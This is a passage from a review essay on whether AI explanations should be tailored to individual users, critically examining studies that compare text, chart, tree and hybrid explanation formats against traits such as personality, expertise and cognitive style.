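Khadar and colleagues then found more relationships using generalised additive models, in which the effect of a trait can follow a curve and traits can act in combination. As conscientiousness increased, the change in people's confidence rose sharply, dipped and then rose a little. Neuroticism and hours of experience with machine learning together predicted changes in trust (p = 0.003), and openness and hours of experience together predicted changes in confidence (p = 0.015). The adjusted R² of the combined models was between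 0.22 and 0.26.

The researchers call this analysis exploratory, with good reason. They tried curves only after straight-line fits had shown little. Twelve characteristics and five outcomes make 60 possible relationships, before counting combinations, and about three of those would look significant by chance. A flexible curve can also fit chance patterns in the data, and only a test on new participants could show whether it holds.

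To explain the curve, Khadar and colleagues suggest that very conscientious people were too cautious to report high confidence, while careless people were openly unsure. That may be right, but the opposite curve would have been about as easy to explain after the fact. The results from the combined models are about trust and confidence, so they don't show who made better decisions.

### What one format can't show

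Nimmo and colleagues showed all their participants highlighted words and a bar chart, and Khadar and colleagues showed all of theirs a SHAP chart. Neither group compared formats, so neither tested whether different people need different ones. Nimmo and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study.

A trait that doesn't affect people's scores with one format can still determine which format is best for them. Suppose younger and older people both score 9 with a bar chart, but younger people score 11 with a sentence and older people score 8. A study that tests only the chart would find no effect of age, although younger people should get the sentence and older people the chart.

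Older participants in the toxic-comments study understood less, but the bar chart may still have been the best format for them. Nimmo and colleagues raise this problem when they ask what kind of design would help older users.

Khadar and colleagues offer another reason for the conflicting findings on traits. They point out that traits have mattered mostly when explanations taught people about a system, for example why a music service recommended a song. When people needed explanations to make a decision, as in their own study, traits mattered little. If this is right, a trait that predicts how someone responds to explanations of song recommendations may not predict how they respond to explanations that help them make decisions in a hospital.

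### Birdwatchers with text or pictures

*Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (Farmer and Ho, 2025) compared both explanation formats and user traits in a geography-guessing task. The study examined when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, and found that the effect of the format depended on people's openness and experience.

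That is an interaction, but it isn't necessarily a crossover, because one format could still be the best for everyone.

Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) give enough detail in *Imperfections of XAI* to look for a crossover. They asked 136 people to identify birds in 12 photographs. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with an explanation and answered again. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. For about half of the participants, the explanation was a written description of the bird's features, such as the colour of its head. The others saw the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data.

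Spitzer and colleagues tested participants' knowledge of birds before the task and classed 83 as experts and 53 as non-experts. They measured how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's answer when it was right. Experts switched more often with pictures, and non-experts with text (p = 0.040 for the interaction). The researchers suggest that non-experts found the pictures hard to use because they had to identify the birds in them too.

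This looks like a crossover, but switching to good advice is only part of the task, because people must also hold on to their own answer when the advice is bad. The accuracy figures cover both:

| Group | Measure | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Final accuracy | 56.9% | 55.4% |
| Experts | Improvement over first answers | 8.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Non-experts | Final accuracy | 45.8% | 43.0% |
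| Non-experts | Improvement over first answers | 39.6 points | 34.7 points |

Both experts and non-experts ended up slightly more accurate with text than with pictures. Experts improved more with pictures, but by less than one percentage point. Giving pictures to experts and text to everyone else would raise the average improvement by about half a point over giving everyone text. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant interaction between expertise and format in overall performance.

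Cognitive style did predict which format worked better. Participants filled in a questionnaire about whether they take in words or images more easily. Those with a more verbal style performed better with text, and those with a less verbal style performed better with pictures (p = 0.044). Of all the findings on traits, this comes closest to the evidence needed to justify matching, because the best format seems to differ between people and the study measured performance.

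This result calls for caution because Spitzer and colleagues tested 18 hypotheses and counted p-values below 0.1 as significant. With that many tests, one or two would pass by chance, and a p-value of 0.044 would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. The interaction also shows that the gap between the formats changes with verbal style, but not that it reliably reverses.

Earlier research also makes the finding less likely to hold up. Matching lessons to visual and verbal learning styles has mostly failed in well-designed experiments, and Tambwekar and Gombolay found no effect of the same distinction on how well people predicted a car's behaviour. One more experiment with a borderline result is therefore only weak evidence.

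The formats also differed in content, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge. A description gives what the AI supposedly saw in the photograph, while three similar photographs can show that the AI is confusing several species.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

The bird study also shows that a format can help or mislead people depending on what it contains. Spitzer and colleagues chose the explanations so that half were wrong, independently of whether the AI's answer was right. A wrong description contained a factual error about the species the AI had named. In a wrong set of pictures, at least two of the three showed some other species.

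Pictures had a strong effect on experts. When the AI's answer was wrong and the experts' first answer was right, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the pictures didn't match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if all three pictures matched it. Matching pictures made a wrong answer look well supported. Descriptions had no such effect.

Mismatched pictures weren't a reliable sign that the AI's answer was wrong, either. The three pictures showed different species from one another in 90% of cases when the answer was right and the pictures were wrong, but in only 40% when both were wrong. An expert who doubted the AI because its pictures didn't match would therefore often have rejected correct answers.

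Cognitive style also made a difference. When descriptions were wrong rather than correct, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 51.0% among people with a verbal style, and from 50.0% to 44.1% among people with a visual style. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that verbal people rely more on text and therefore lose more accuracy when it is wrong.

If so, matching formats to people could be risky, because the people who find a format easiest might also be the easiest to mislead with it. But the verbal participants were also the most affected by wrong pictures, which didn't match their style, so they may simply have paid more attention to explanations of any kind. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the percentages are consistent with only 16 verbal people in the text group.

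Spitzer and colleagues also cite Szymanski and colleagues (2021), who compared visual and textual explanations, as a sign that visual information can overwhelm people. This fits with the non-experts' trouble with pictures. It's a reason to be careful about showing pictures to novices, but it doesn't establish that experts need them.

### AI background

Knowledge of AI seems more likely than personality to predict the format that suits a person, since engineers have seen many charts of feature weights and most other people have seen none. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) studied how people's perceptions of AI explanations depend on whether they have a background in AI. They describe a gap between the developers who create explanations and the people who use them, so users may not understand an explanation as its designers intended.

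This difference in perception gives designers a good reason to test explanations on people other than their colleagues. It doesn't show that people with and without an AI background perform best with different formats. Designers could respond by finding one format that both groups interpret correctly.

In the study by Nimmo and colleagues, experience with AI did not predict understanding. But almost all participants rated their experience between 1 and 4 on a scale that went up to 10, so there were hardly any experts to compare with the novices. Khadar and colleagues admitted only people who answered at least half of the AI knowledge questions correctly, which excluded those who might have found a SHAP chart most confusing. A study with few or no participants at one end of the range could easily miss an effect of AI background.

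In Khadar's study, people with more experience of machine learning were more likely to write, when describing their decisions, that they had leaned towards the AI's opinion (correlations of about 0.3), and somewhat more likely to mention the SHAP values (about 0.2). The model was right only half the time on these cases, so leaning towards it was no advantage. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that a technical chart is safe for technically experienced people just because they can read it.

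The clearest evidence that such knowledge affects performance with different formats is still Tambwekar and Gombolay's driving study, where the decision tree's advantage over text depended on computing experience. But the published figures don't establish that the best format differed between more and less experienced participants.

### Traits that predict what people like

Many of the findings that supporters of personalisation cite are about preferences. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) summarise several in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*. Kouki and colleagues found that people's level of neuroticism affected whether they preferred a recommendation to be explained in terms of the item, themselves or other people. Naveed and colleagues found that rational and intuitive decision-makers preferred different explanations when choosing a camera.

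Millecamp and colleagues varied the format, explaining song recommendations either with a sentence alone or with a sentence and graphs. People who knew little about music preferred the sentence alone, while people low in openness preferred to have the graphs as well. These preferences may be enough to choose a format for a song recommender, since its main purpose is to please people, but they would be a poor guide to choosing one for a radiologist.

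In a much larger study, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 people to imagine that an AI had made a decision about them, such as refusing a loan or recommending a film. Each participant read six explanations of the decision and ranked them. All six were text. They differed in how many reasons they gave and in what they compared the person's case with:

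- The "complete" explanation listed all the reasons for the decision.
- The "counterfactual" explanation described what would have changed the result, such as having a job and a higher income.
- Two explanations compared the person with someone who had received the opposite decision, or with their own situation at an earlier time.
- Two others described a similar person who had received the same decision, one of them briefly and one in detail.

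On average, people ranked the complete explanation highest for trust, usefulness, understandability, level of detail and overall preference, but they found it harder to pick out the important information in it than in four of the other explanations. After a refused loan, however, people liked the counterfactual explanation and the comparison with a successful applicant best, perhaps because these showed them what they could change.

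In written comments, 14 people objected to being compared with others, while 17 liked comparisons with typical or similar people. But age, gender, education and decision-making style only weakly predicted such differences. In Ahn and colleagues' model, these traits act partly through chains of other factors. For example, men were more likely to be rational decision-makers (standardised effect 0.19), and rational decision-makers felt they had more opportunity to look into the decision (0.12). Multiplying these gives the effect of the whole chain, about 0.02, which is far too small to help choose someone's explanation.

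Ahn and colleagues found differences in how much people liked each explanation and how understandable they thought it was, but didn't test whether people understood it. They varied the content of the explanations, not their format, so their title applies more to which reasons to give people than to whether to put those reasons in a chart.

*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which Tsai and Brusilovsky compared twelve visual and three text explanations in a system that recommended people to meet at a conference. Participants preferred the visual explanations, but the type they preferred was not always the most effective.

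### Need for cognition and the decision to read

Need for cognition may be a better predictor of whether people read an explanation than of which format they understand. In a study by Millecamp and colleagues, people had to click to see why a music service had recommended a song. Their need for cognition affected how explanations changed their confidence in the playlists they made. In a follow-up study, the explanations were always visible, and the effect disappeared.

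This may mean that people who enjoy thinking hard are more willing to click. If so, a designer could solve the problem by removing the need to click, without measuring anyone's personality.

Conati and colleagues found something similar with a computer tutor. The tutor teaches university students an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, in which each variable needs a value that satisfies a set of rules, as in a sudoku. It tracks how students use its tools and gives a hint when their behaviour resembles that of earlier students who learned little. For instance, if a student keeps pressing the button that solves the problem automatically, the tutor may suggest using it less often. The researchers added an optional explanation, six pages of text and graphics, of why the student had received the hint and how the tutor had chosen it.

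Students who had access to the explanations trusted the hints more and found them more useful. But those with a low need for cognition spent less time on the explanations than other students. Students low in conscientiousness learned more when the hints came with explanations, while Bahel and colleagues report that highly conscientious students learned less.

If highly conscientious students really learned less with explanations, this would be a crossover in performance between having an explanation and having none. It would help a designer decide whom to give explanations to, but not which format to use.

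### Redesigning explanations for particular students

Bahel and colleagues used these findings to redesign the tutor's explanations for students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness, who seemed likely to benefit from explanations but unlikely to open them. The researchers kept the content the same but changed its delivery. The first page now opened automatically next to the hint. If a student tried to close it within 27 seconds, a box appeared stressing the value of reading on and asking whether they were sure. In the earlier study, students with a high need for cognition had spent a median of 27 seconds on the explanations.

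The researchers recruited only students who scored below the median on both traits. They analysed 20 who used the new version and 16 who used the original:

| Result | New version | Original version |
|---|---|---|
| Students who went beyond the first page | 14 of 20 | 3 of 16 |
| Attention to explanations, per hint | 34.1 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Learning gain, as a share of the possible maximum | 0.7 | 0.2 |

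The difference in learning was 2.88 standard deviations, which is larger than the 1.67 that trainees gained from explanatory text in the wiring experiment and surprisingly large for a change in how a page opens. The result needs to be replicated because the study had so few students.

Reading the explanations also may not have caused the improvement. Across all students, those who paid more attention to the explanations tended to learn more (a correlation of 0.5). But two students in the original group read by far the most and learned very little, and one of them did worse on the test after the lesson than on the test before it. The warning box probably didn't contribute much, because seven of the ten students who saw it closed the page anyway.

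This is some of the strongest evidence that an explanation designed for people with particular traits can help them learn. But it doesn't show that explanations need to be personalised, because the experiment had no students with high scores on the two traits, and they might have learned more with the new version too. Three of the nine students who never opened the original explanations hadn't noticed the button, which could happen to anyone. If the new version is better for all students, the tutor should use it for everyone and skip the personality test.

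The new version may not be better for everyone. Students tended to find it more distracting and confusing, although the differences were not significant, and highly conscientious students may do worse when given explanations at all. To find out, researchers would have to give both versions to students with high and low scores.

Hostetter and colleagues, whose work Bahel and colleagues also summarise, studied another tutor that explained its suggestions in a single sentence, tailored to whether a student mainly wanted to learn or to finish quickly. Students learned more with these sentences. Again, only the content changed, and the format was the same for everyone.

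The explanation a person needs may depend on temporary states, such as tiredness or confusion, as well as on lasting traits. In *Personalizing explanations of AI hints based on user characteristics*, a thesis at the University of British Columbia, Bahel (2024) tried to study how students use explanations when a hint confuses them. None of the students reported being confused by a hint, so this question is still open.

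### How good a predictor would have to be

Few of these studies compared people's performance with different formats:

| Study | What varied | Trait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimmo and colleagues | Nothing | Age, openness | Main effects on understanding |
| Khadar and colleagues | Nothing | Personality, experience | Exploratory effects on trust and confidence |
| Farmer and Ho | Format | Openness, experience | Interaction, not necessarily a crossover |
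| Spitzer and colleagues | Format and content | Verbal style, expertise | Possible crossovers in performance |
| Ehsan and colleagues | People's background | AI background | Difference in perception |
| Ahn and colleagues | Content | Education, decision-making style | Differences in liking |
| Conati and colleagues | Explanation or none | Conscientiousness | Possible crossover in learning |
| Bahel and colleagues | Delivery | Low need for cognition and conscientiousness | Benefit for the target group only |

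Suppose that a larger study did find a trait that predicts the best format. Its usefulness would depend on how strongly it predicts the difference between a person's scores with two formats. Let text be better than a tree by m points on average, and let this advantage vary between people with a standard deviation of s. The trait has a correlation of r with the advantage, and the system shows the tree only to people for whom it predicts that the tree will be better. If everything follows a normal distribution, the gain over giving everyone text is

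$$G = r s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{r s}\right) - m\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{r s}\right)$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given value.

If the average advantage over the tree were 1 point, with a standard deviation of 2, the tree would still be better for about 31% of people, and a perfect predictor would raise the average score by 0.40 points. Suppose instead that a set of traits explained 11% of the variation in that advantage, as age and personality did for understanding in the toxic-comments study. Predictions from those traits would have a correlation of 0.33 with the advantage. The system would then switch only about 7% of people to the tree and raise the average score by 0.02 points, a twentieth of the perfect predictor's gain.

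If neither format were better on average, using the same weak traits to choose formats would achieve a third of the possible gain, or 0.26 points out of 0.80. So traits are most useful when the formats are about equally good overall and people differ a lot in which one suits them. If one format is clearly better on average, as language was for spotting bad advice in the driving study, a weak trait will hardly ever justify giving someone the other format.

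The system also has to measure the trait. Short questionnaires add error, which lowers the correlation further, and Nimmo and colleagues doubt that anyone will fill in a long one unless they expect to use a system repeatedly. Bahel and colleagues hope to avoid questionnaires by detecting traits from clicks and eye movements. Khadar and colleagues suggest recording how people interact with explanations over time, much as online shops record what customers look at.

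A system that people use often may be able to test the formats on each person directly instead of asking 44 questions about personality. It could show the person each format several times on practice cases with known answers and count the mistakes. This takes enough trials to separate a real difference from luck, but it measures the performance that the trait is supposed to predict.

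## Is it better to fit the format to the task, or to show several formats at once?

A designer who can't tell which format suits each person has two simpler options. One is to choose the format by task, which requires testing the formats but no information about individuals. The other is to show more than one format and let people use whichever they need.

### Does the kind of explanation matter on average?

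Pooled experiments give little sign that any one kind of explanation is best. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants made choices that were either right or wrong, such as whether a mushroom was edible or a borrower would repay a loan. Those given an AI's prediction and an explanation did better than those with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but most of that benefit came from the prediction. Adding an explanation improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations over the prediction alone, so the average person with an explanation would beat about 54% of people given only the prediction, where 50% would mean no effect.

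Even 0.09 may be an overestimate. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was 0.05, which could be due to chance, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28.

Haag also compared three kinds of explanation, each against the prediction alone:

| Kind of explanation | What it tells people | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which features counted | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
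| Example-based | Which known cases are similar | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the result | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between the three were not significant (p = 0.49). Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task may matter more than what kind of explanation it is. He draws on cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991. According to the theory, people do better when information comes in a form that suits the mental work the task requires, because otherwise they have to translate it first.

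An average effect near zero is compatible with this idea. Suppose charts raise scores by 0.3 standard deviations in half of all tasks and lower them by 0.3 in the other half, and text does the reverse. Both formats then have an average effect of zero, but choosing the right one for each task would raise scores by 0.3. Opposite effects on different people can also cancel out in an average, but Haag could not check for them because most of the studies did not report the relevant traits.

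The pooled studies provide only modest evidence of such opposite effects. About half of the variation between their results was beyond what sampling error would produce (I² = 50%), and that share fell to 15% when Haag removed the five most extreme of the 68 comparisons. Large opposite effects therefore seem uncommon, although removing extreme results is bound to make the rest look more alike.

The three categories also describe content more than format. Feature attribution, for example, includes both highlighting the important parts of a photograph, which helped visitors to an art festival judge mushrooms, and showing how much each fact about a borrower counted, which sometimes led people to make worse lending decisions. The meta-analysis therefore can't show whether a tree works better than a sentence. It also leaves out studies in which people predict what a model will do, such as the driving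 study by Tambwekar and Gombolay.

### Rules or weights?

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested the fit between format and task directly. They trained one neural network to sort wines by quality and another to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, using six attributes for each. They then explained each network with rules and with weights. The rules were a decision tree two or three levels deep. The weights were a table showing each attribute multiplied by a fixed factor and the results added up. A positive total meant one answer and a negative total meant the other.

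The 340 participants completed over 27,000 trials. Each person saw rules, weights or a "hybrid", and worked with either wines or mushrooms. In the first 40 trials, they predicted the network's answer and then learned what it was. In the next 40, they tried to reverse the network's answer by changing one attribute as little as possible. For this what-if task, they had to work out what would happen if, say, the wine had more alcohol. The explanation was on screen in half of the trials, and people had to remember it in the others.

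The table shows which format won where, counting only differences with p < 0.005:

| Task | Mushrooms | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| Predict with the explanation on screen | Rules, 78.7% against 65.6% | No clear difference |
| Predict from memory | No clear difference | Weights, 72.3% against 63.9% |
| Reverse the network's answer | No clear difference | Weights, 43.6% against 26.8% |

The type of data only partly explains these results. Bin Rawshan and colleagues summarise them as rules suiting mushrooms and weights suiting wine, and point out that the mushroom data are less linear, so a sum of weighted attributes describes them less well, and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. But when people could see the wine tree, they predicted the network's answer 74.8% of the time, so the tree seems to have been at least as good as the weights for that task. The weights did better with wine only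 when people had to rely on memory or reverse the network's answer.

Choosing the format by task could therefore be worthwhile. Suppose people spend half their time making predictions about mushrooms with the explanation on screen and half trying to reverse the network's answer about wine. Using weights for both tasks would give an average of 54.6%, and using rules for both would give 52.8%. Using rules for the mushrooms and weights for the wine would give 61.2%, a gain of 6.6 points over the best single format. Matching pictures and text to people's knowledge of birds would have gained only about half a point in the study by Spitzer and colleagues. The 6.6 points are a best case, because the formats differed most on these two tasks. In the three cells of the table with no clear difference, the choice would matter much less.

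In the driving simulator, the best format also depended on the goal. Sentences did well at helping people reject bad advice, and trees at stopping repeated mistakes.

### How a simulated reader chooses a strategy

To find out why the formats differed, Bin Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 students to think aloud while using the explanations. The students used seven strategies. To predict an answer from weights, some did rough sums, while others went by a general sense that, for example, high alcohol pushes the answer one way. To predict one from the tree, they followed the branches. To reverse an answer, they worked backwards from the weights by calculation or intuition, moved a value across a threshold at the top or bottom of the tree, or repeated the change they had made last time.

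The researchers then built these strategies into CoXAM, a computer model of a person reading an explanation. It has three main parts.

The model of memory determines which facts the simulated reader can recall. Each fact, such as a weight or a threshold, has an activation

$$A = \ln\left(\sum_j t_j^{-0.5}\right) - m + \varepsilon$$

where t is the number of seconds since each past use, m counts mismatches with what the reader is looking for, and ε is random noise. The reader recalls the fact only if A is above a threshold. Leaving out mismatches and noise, a fact last used 100 seconds ago has an activation of −2.3. If the reader used it again 4 seconds ago, its activation is −0.5. A weight is a single fact, but each test in a tree involves an attribute, a threshold and two branches, and forgetting any of them can send the reader the wrong way. This fits the human results. Taking the tree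 away lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 points, while taking the weights away made no significant difference.

Another part turns evidence into a choice. The simulated reader answers quickly and usually correctly when the evidence clearly favours one answer, but takes longer and makes more mistakes when the evidence is mixed.

Finally, a controller chooses the strategy. It is a small neural network that learned by trial and error on other data sets, with a reward of

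$$V = U - \gamma T$$

where U is the chance of success, T is the time the strategy takes and γ is the cost of a second. In simulated trials with the wine explanation on screen, following the tree was right 72.1% of the time and took 8.7 seconds. Judging the weights by feel was right 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds. The extra 3.4 points of accuracy cost 2.5 seconds, so a reader should switch to the tree if a second is worth more than about 1.4 points. The model's simulated readers did tend to prefer the tree when they had experience of both formats.

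On the prediction task, the model's accuracy was within about 2 points of people's on average, and the correlation across the twelve conditions was 0.91. It matched people less closely on the what-if task, with a typical error of 5.5 points and a correlation of 0.72. The researchers had already tuned three settings to each participant's answers, so this agreement shows that the model can describe the results, but not that it could predict the winner in a new task.

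The simulation suggests why people did so badly with rules on the wine what-if task. When simulated readers pushed a value across a threshold, they reversed the tree's answer 61% of the time but the network's answer only 33% of the time. The tree only approximated the network, and its answer changed at different values. People may therefore have read the tree correctly and still failed. If so, a more faithful tree would help, and advising people to change values by more than the tree implies might help too.

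CoXAM could in principle also help match formats to people, because its settings for memory and for how much people value their time vary from person to person. Someone with a poor memory might do better with weights. The researchers haven't tested this, and it would be easier to leave the tree on the screen. They also excluted 300 people, nearly half of everyone who took part, for failing a comprehension check on the interface and explanations. This group may have included the people who struggled most with one of the formats and had the most to gain from a different one.

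### When the situation changes what people want

The same person can want different explanations from one minute to the next. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, showed 17 people six scenes in which an automated home or office did something puzzling. In one scene, the lights were at 70%. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room. The counterfactual explanation was that the lights would be at 100% if a device were connected to the projector. Participants ranked the two explanations and the option of having none.

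Neither explanation was a clear favourite overall. People tended to prefer the causal one under time pressure, and the counterfactual one when they wanted to change the outcome and the explanation gave them something they could do. Those who had said beforehand that they liked solutions and short explanations chose counterfactuals more often, while those who liked reasons and longer explanations chose causal ones more often.

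They also rated the language of the causal explanations much higher, at 4.24 out of 5 against 2.94 for the counterfactuals, while the ratings for content were nearly equal. Clumsy wording may therefore have put people off counterfactuals when they were in a hurry. People also favoured causal explanations in the earliest scenes, so if everyone saw the scenes in the same order, that order could explain part of the apparent effect of time pressure.

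The study had 17 participants, recruited through personal contacts, so it can only suggest what to test next. Both explanations were sentences, so the choice was about content rather than format, and Trapp and colleagues did not measure whether people understood the system better or fixed the problem faster. But much of what seemed to matter would not require a profile of the user. The system can check whether the person could change anything. It can't easily detect whether they want to, but a button labelled "How do I change this?" would let them ask.

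### Do two formats work better than one?

We can't answer this question from Bin Rawshan and colleagues' hybrid, because participants saw either rules or weights on each trial, chosen at random.

Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) showed formats together in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*. They split 375 people into six groups and asked them to judge how credible online claims were, on a scale from 1 to 100. Five of the groups had help from an AI. Its text explanation gave a verdict, the probability that the claim was true, the number of articles for and against it, and the average credibility of the sources. The audio version was a computer voice reading the same text, and the graphic version put the figures into two bar charts and a pie chart. Each person rated four claims, and a rating was correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale.

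| What people received | Correct ratings |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 34.1% |
| Graphics | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Graphics and text | 49.6% |
| Graphics and audio | 55.3% |
| Audio | 55.6% |

Adding text to the graphics raised accuracy by 11 points, and adding audio raised it by nearly 17. But adding graphics to text or audio made no significant difference, so these combinations were only about as good as the better of their two formats alone.

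Combining formats is therefore useful when a designer doesn't know which one works best. Showing only graphics would have led to much worse results, and adding text would have avoided this without any testing. A designer who already knew that text or audio worked best would have gained nothing by adding graphics.

But the AI was always right, so people could score well by copying its percentage, and accuracy partly measures how readily they agreed with it. They agreed more as they went on, and the share of correct ratings rose from 35.5% for first ratings to 63.2% for fourth ratings. A voice that makes people accept good advice might also make them accept bad advice, a problem Kayser and colleagues found with text explanations of chest X-rays. The experiment also had no group that received the AI's verdict without an explanation, so the verdict alone may account for much of the improvement.

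### Most people like having both

People often ask for more than one format when given the option. In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues tested text, visual and hybrid explanations in an app for people with chronic pain. The app asks about a recent flare-up and then recommends an activity, such as a mindfulness exercise. The text explained why negative emotions can make pain feel worse. The visual display listed the themes in the person's answers and highlighted the ones that had led to the recommendation, and the hybrid showed both the text and the display.

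Of the 262 participants, 143 used the text first and 119 used the visual display first. All then used the hybrid. About 74% of those who started with text preferred the hybrid, as did about 84% of those who started with the visual display. Many people found the text informative but hard to scan. The display gave them a quick overview, but some saw it as a summary of their own answers rather than an explanation. A few found the combination overwhelming or saw no point in the pictures.

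People's need for cognition had a small effect on their ratings. The table shows how many points higher or lower people rated the hybrid than the single format, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Rating | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +1.9 | −4.0 | 0.024 |
| Transparency | +1.9 | −3.7 | 0.027 |
| Usefulness | +1.6 | −3.9 | 0.039 |

People who enjoy thinking were less keen on the fuller explanation. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this may be because most participants agreed with the app's recommendations. In earlier research they cite, such people wanted more explanation only when a recommendation surprised them.

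These results are a weak reason to give the two groups different formats. The gaps are about 0.3 standard deviations and would not be statistically significant after correcting for the researchers' ten comparisons of this kind. More importantly, both groups preferred the hybrid by about the same margin when asked to choose, with average scores of 3.99 and 4.07 out of 5. The researchers also report that participants overall found the hybrid significantly more useful than either single format, but this is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table, which are close to zero or negative.

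Another trait, being easy to satisfy, had a larger effect on ratings but was no more useful for choosing a format. People who described themselves this way rated explanations 10 to 15 points higher in general, so a system that learned from ratings might mistake an easily pleased user for one who had found the right format.

People always saw the hybrid second, so they had more practice with the app by then. The study also didn't measure understanding. Szymanski and colleagues warn that lay users sometimes prefer explanations they do worse with, and recommend testing understanding in future work.

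### Choosing a pair that corrects misreadings

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing a second explanation to correct misunderstandings that the first may cause. Suppose an AI predicts that a man has a high risk of a heart attack, and cholesterol is at the top of a list of features that contributed to the prediction. He might conclude that lowering his cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual explanation could show him that lowering his blood pressure and exercising more would change the prediction. If he saw only that, he might think that blood pressure and exercise were the main causes of his risk. With both explanations, he can see which feature contributed most to the prediction and what he could do to change it.

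They suggest four criteria for pairing explanations. The second explanation should add something new, may be more general or more detailed than the first, should repeat little of it, and should share enough context for people to connect the two. A counterfactual would add little to a set of decision rules, because both describe the values that determine the result. A ranking of features across all patients would be hard to connect to a counterfactual about one patient.

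The information that explanation Y adds to explanation X is

$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

where H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y and I(X;Y) is the amount the two share. If Y contains 10 units and shares 3 with X, it adds 7. Choosing the pair with the highest gain would be a mistake, because two unrelated explanations share nothing and so score best. Xuan and colleagues therefore want a small overlap, but they don't specify how small, and they offer no single way of measuring H. The formula is more useful for organising a designer's judgement than for replacing it.

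It does suggest why charts added so little in the study of online claims. They repeated figures already in the text, which made *I* nearly as large as *H*. In the pain app, the text and the display contained different information, and people valued each for different reasons. Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested their pairs on users, and acknowledge that a complex pair could overload people.

### When a model of each user is unnecessary

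Showing two formats can work as well as matching if each person uses the one that helps them more. In the earlier hypothetical group of ten people, the average score was 7.1 when everyone got text and 7.7 with perfect matching. If people saw both formats and each used the better one, the average would also be 7.7, minus any points lost to the extra reading. A system that identified the right format 80% of the time would reach only 7.3. The combined display would therefore score higher than that system if the extra reading lowered the average by less than 0.4 points, and higher than text for everyone if it lowered the average by less than 0.6.

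The disadvantage of showing several formats at once depends on the setting. Someone choosing an exercise for back pain can spend another half-minute reading, but in the timed rescue that Verhagen and colleagues studied, giving more explanation to people who were doing badly led to lower scores. Extra material can also hinder people who are not rushed, as the added text did for experienced readers of wiring diagrams.

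A menu avoids most of this drawback because people see only the format they pick. But in the group of ten, they would have to pick the right format more than 70% of the time to do better than if everyone got text, the same accuracy an automatic system would need. This seems doubtful, partly because favourite formats were a poor guide in the driving simulator. Robbemond and colleagues also describe a study by Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021) in which people preferred graphical explanations of how long a news article would take to read, but gave more accurate answers with text. Xuan and colleagues add that people who explore explanations freely may never find the one they need, and that the order in which they see explanations can affect what they conclude.

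Letting users choose the format is safest when they can tell whether it works for them. A driver who can't look away from the road knows to ask for audio, and someone who can't read a flowchart usually notices. Letting them choose is riskier when the wrong format feels clear, as a confident sentence explaining bad advice can.

What people see first matters a lot, because many will never open the menu. Szymanski and colleagues suggest showing one part of a hybrid and offering the other on request, though they haven't tested this. The first part should be the format that has worked best for the task, such as the tree for predicting how the network would classify a mushroom. A model of each user would be worth building only if it improved on that default for people who wouldn't switch formats themselves. Even for them, a simpler change might be enough, such as opening the explanation automatically,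 as Bahel and colleagues did.

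## Can language models tailor explanations to each person without misleading them?

In most studies so far, people wrote or drew the explanations in advance, and a designer or a system chose among a few of them. A language model removes that limit. From one set of SHAP values, it can write two plain sentences for a patient, a technical paragraph for a doctor, or the code for a chart. If the reader finds the result too long, the model can shorten it within seconds.

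That makes tailored explanations easy to produce but hard to test on each person. With three formats, a system can try each one several times and count the person's mistakes. But if a language model varies four aspects of a text, such as length and technical detail, at three levels each, there are 3⁴ = 81 versions. Five trials of each would take 405 practice cases. A designer could cut that number by assuming the four aspects work independently, but the system would still need a lot of answers from each person. Asking people whether they like an explanation is much quicker than counting their mistakes.

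### Three ways to fit an explanation to a reader

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, built a system that explains how another system classifies images, such as photographs of birds. The explainer picks a few claims from a fixed list, like "yellow belly" or "black wing", and marks each as true or false. A simulated listener, which is another neural network, reads the claims without the picture and guesses the classifier's answer. Each explanation u gets a score:

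$$\text{score}(u) = \text{fidelity}(u) + \alpha\,P_L(\hat{y}\mid u)$$

Fidelity is the share of claims that are right about the picture, with less credit for correctly stating that something is absent. P_L is the probability the listener gives to the classifier's answer ŷ. The weight α, which the researchers set to 0.2, determines how much P_L counts.

The explainer learns from these scores by direct preference optimisation, a common way of training language models. It produces four explanations of the same picture, and the scores determine which is better in each pair. Training makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely, while a penalty keeps the explainer close to its previous version. The listener then trains on the new explanations, and the cycle repeats. Because the method needs only comparisons, the explainer could also learn from a real person who says which of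 two explanations is better.

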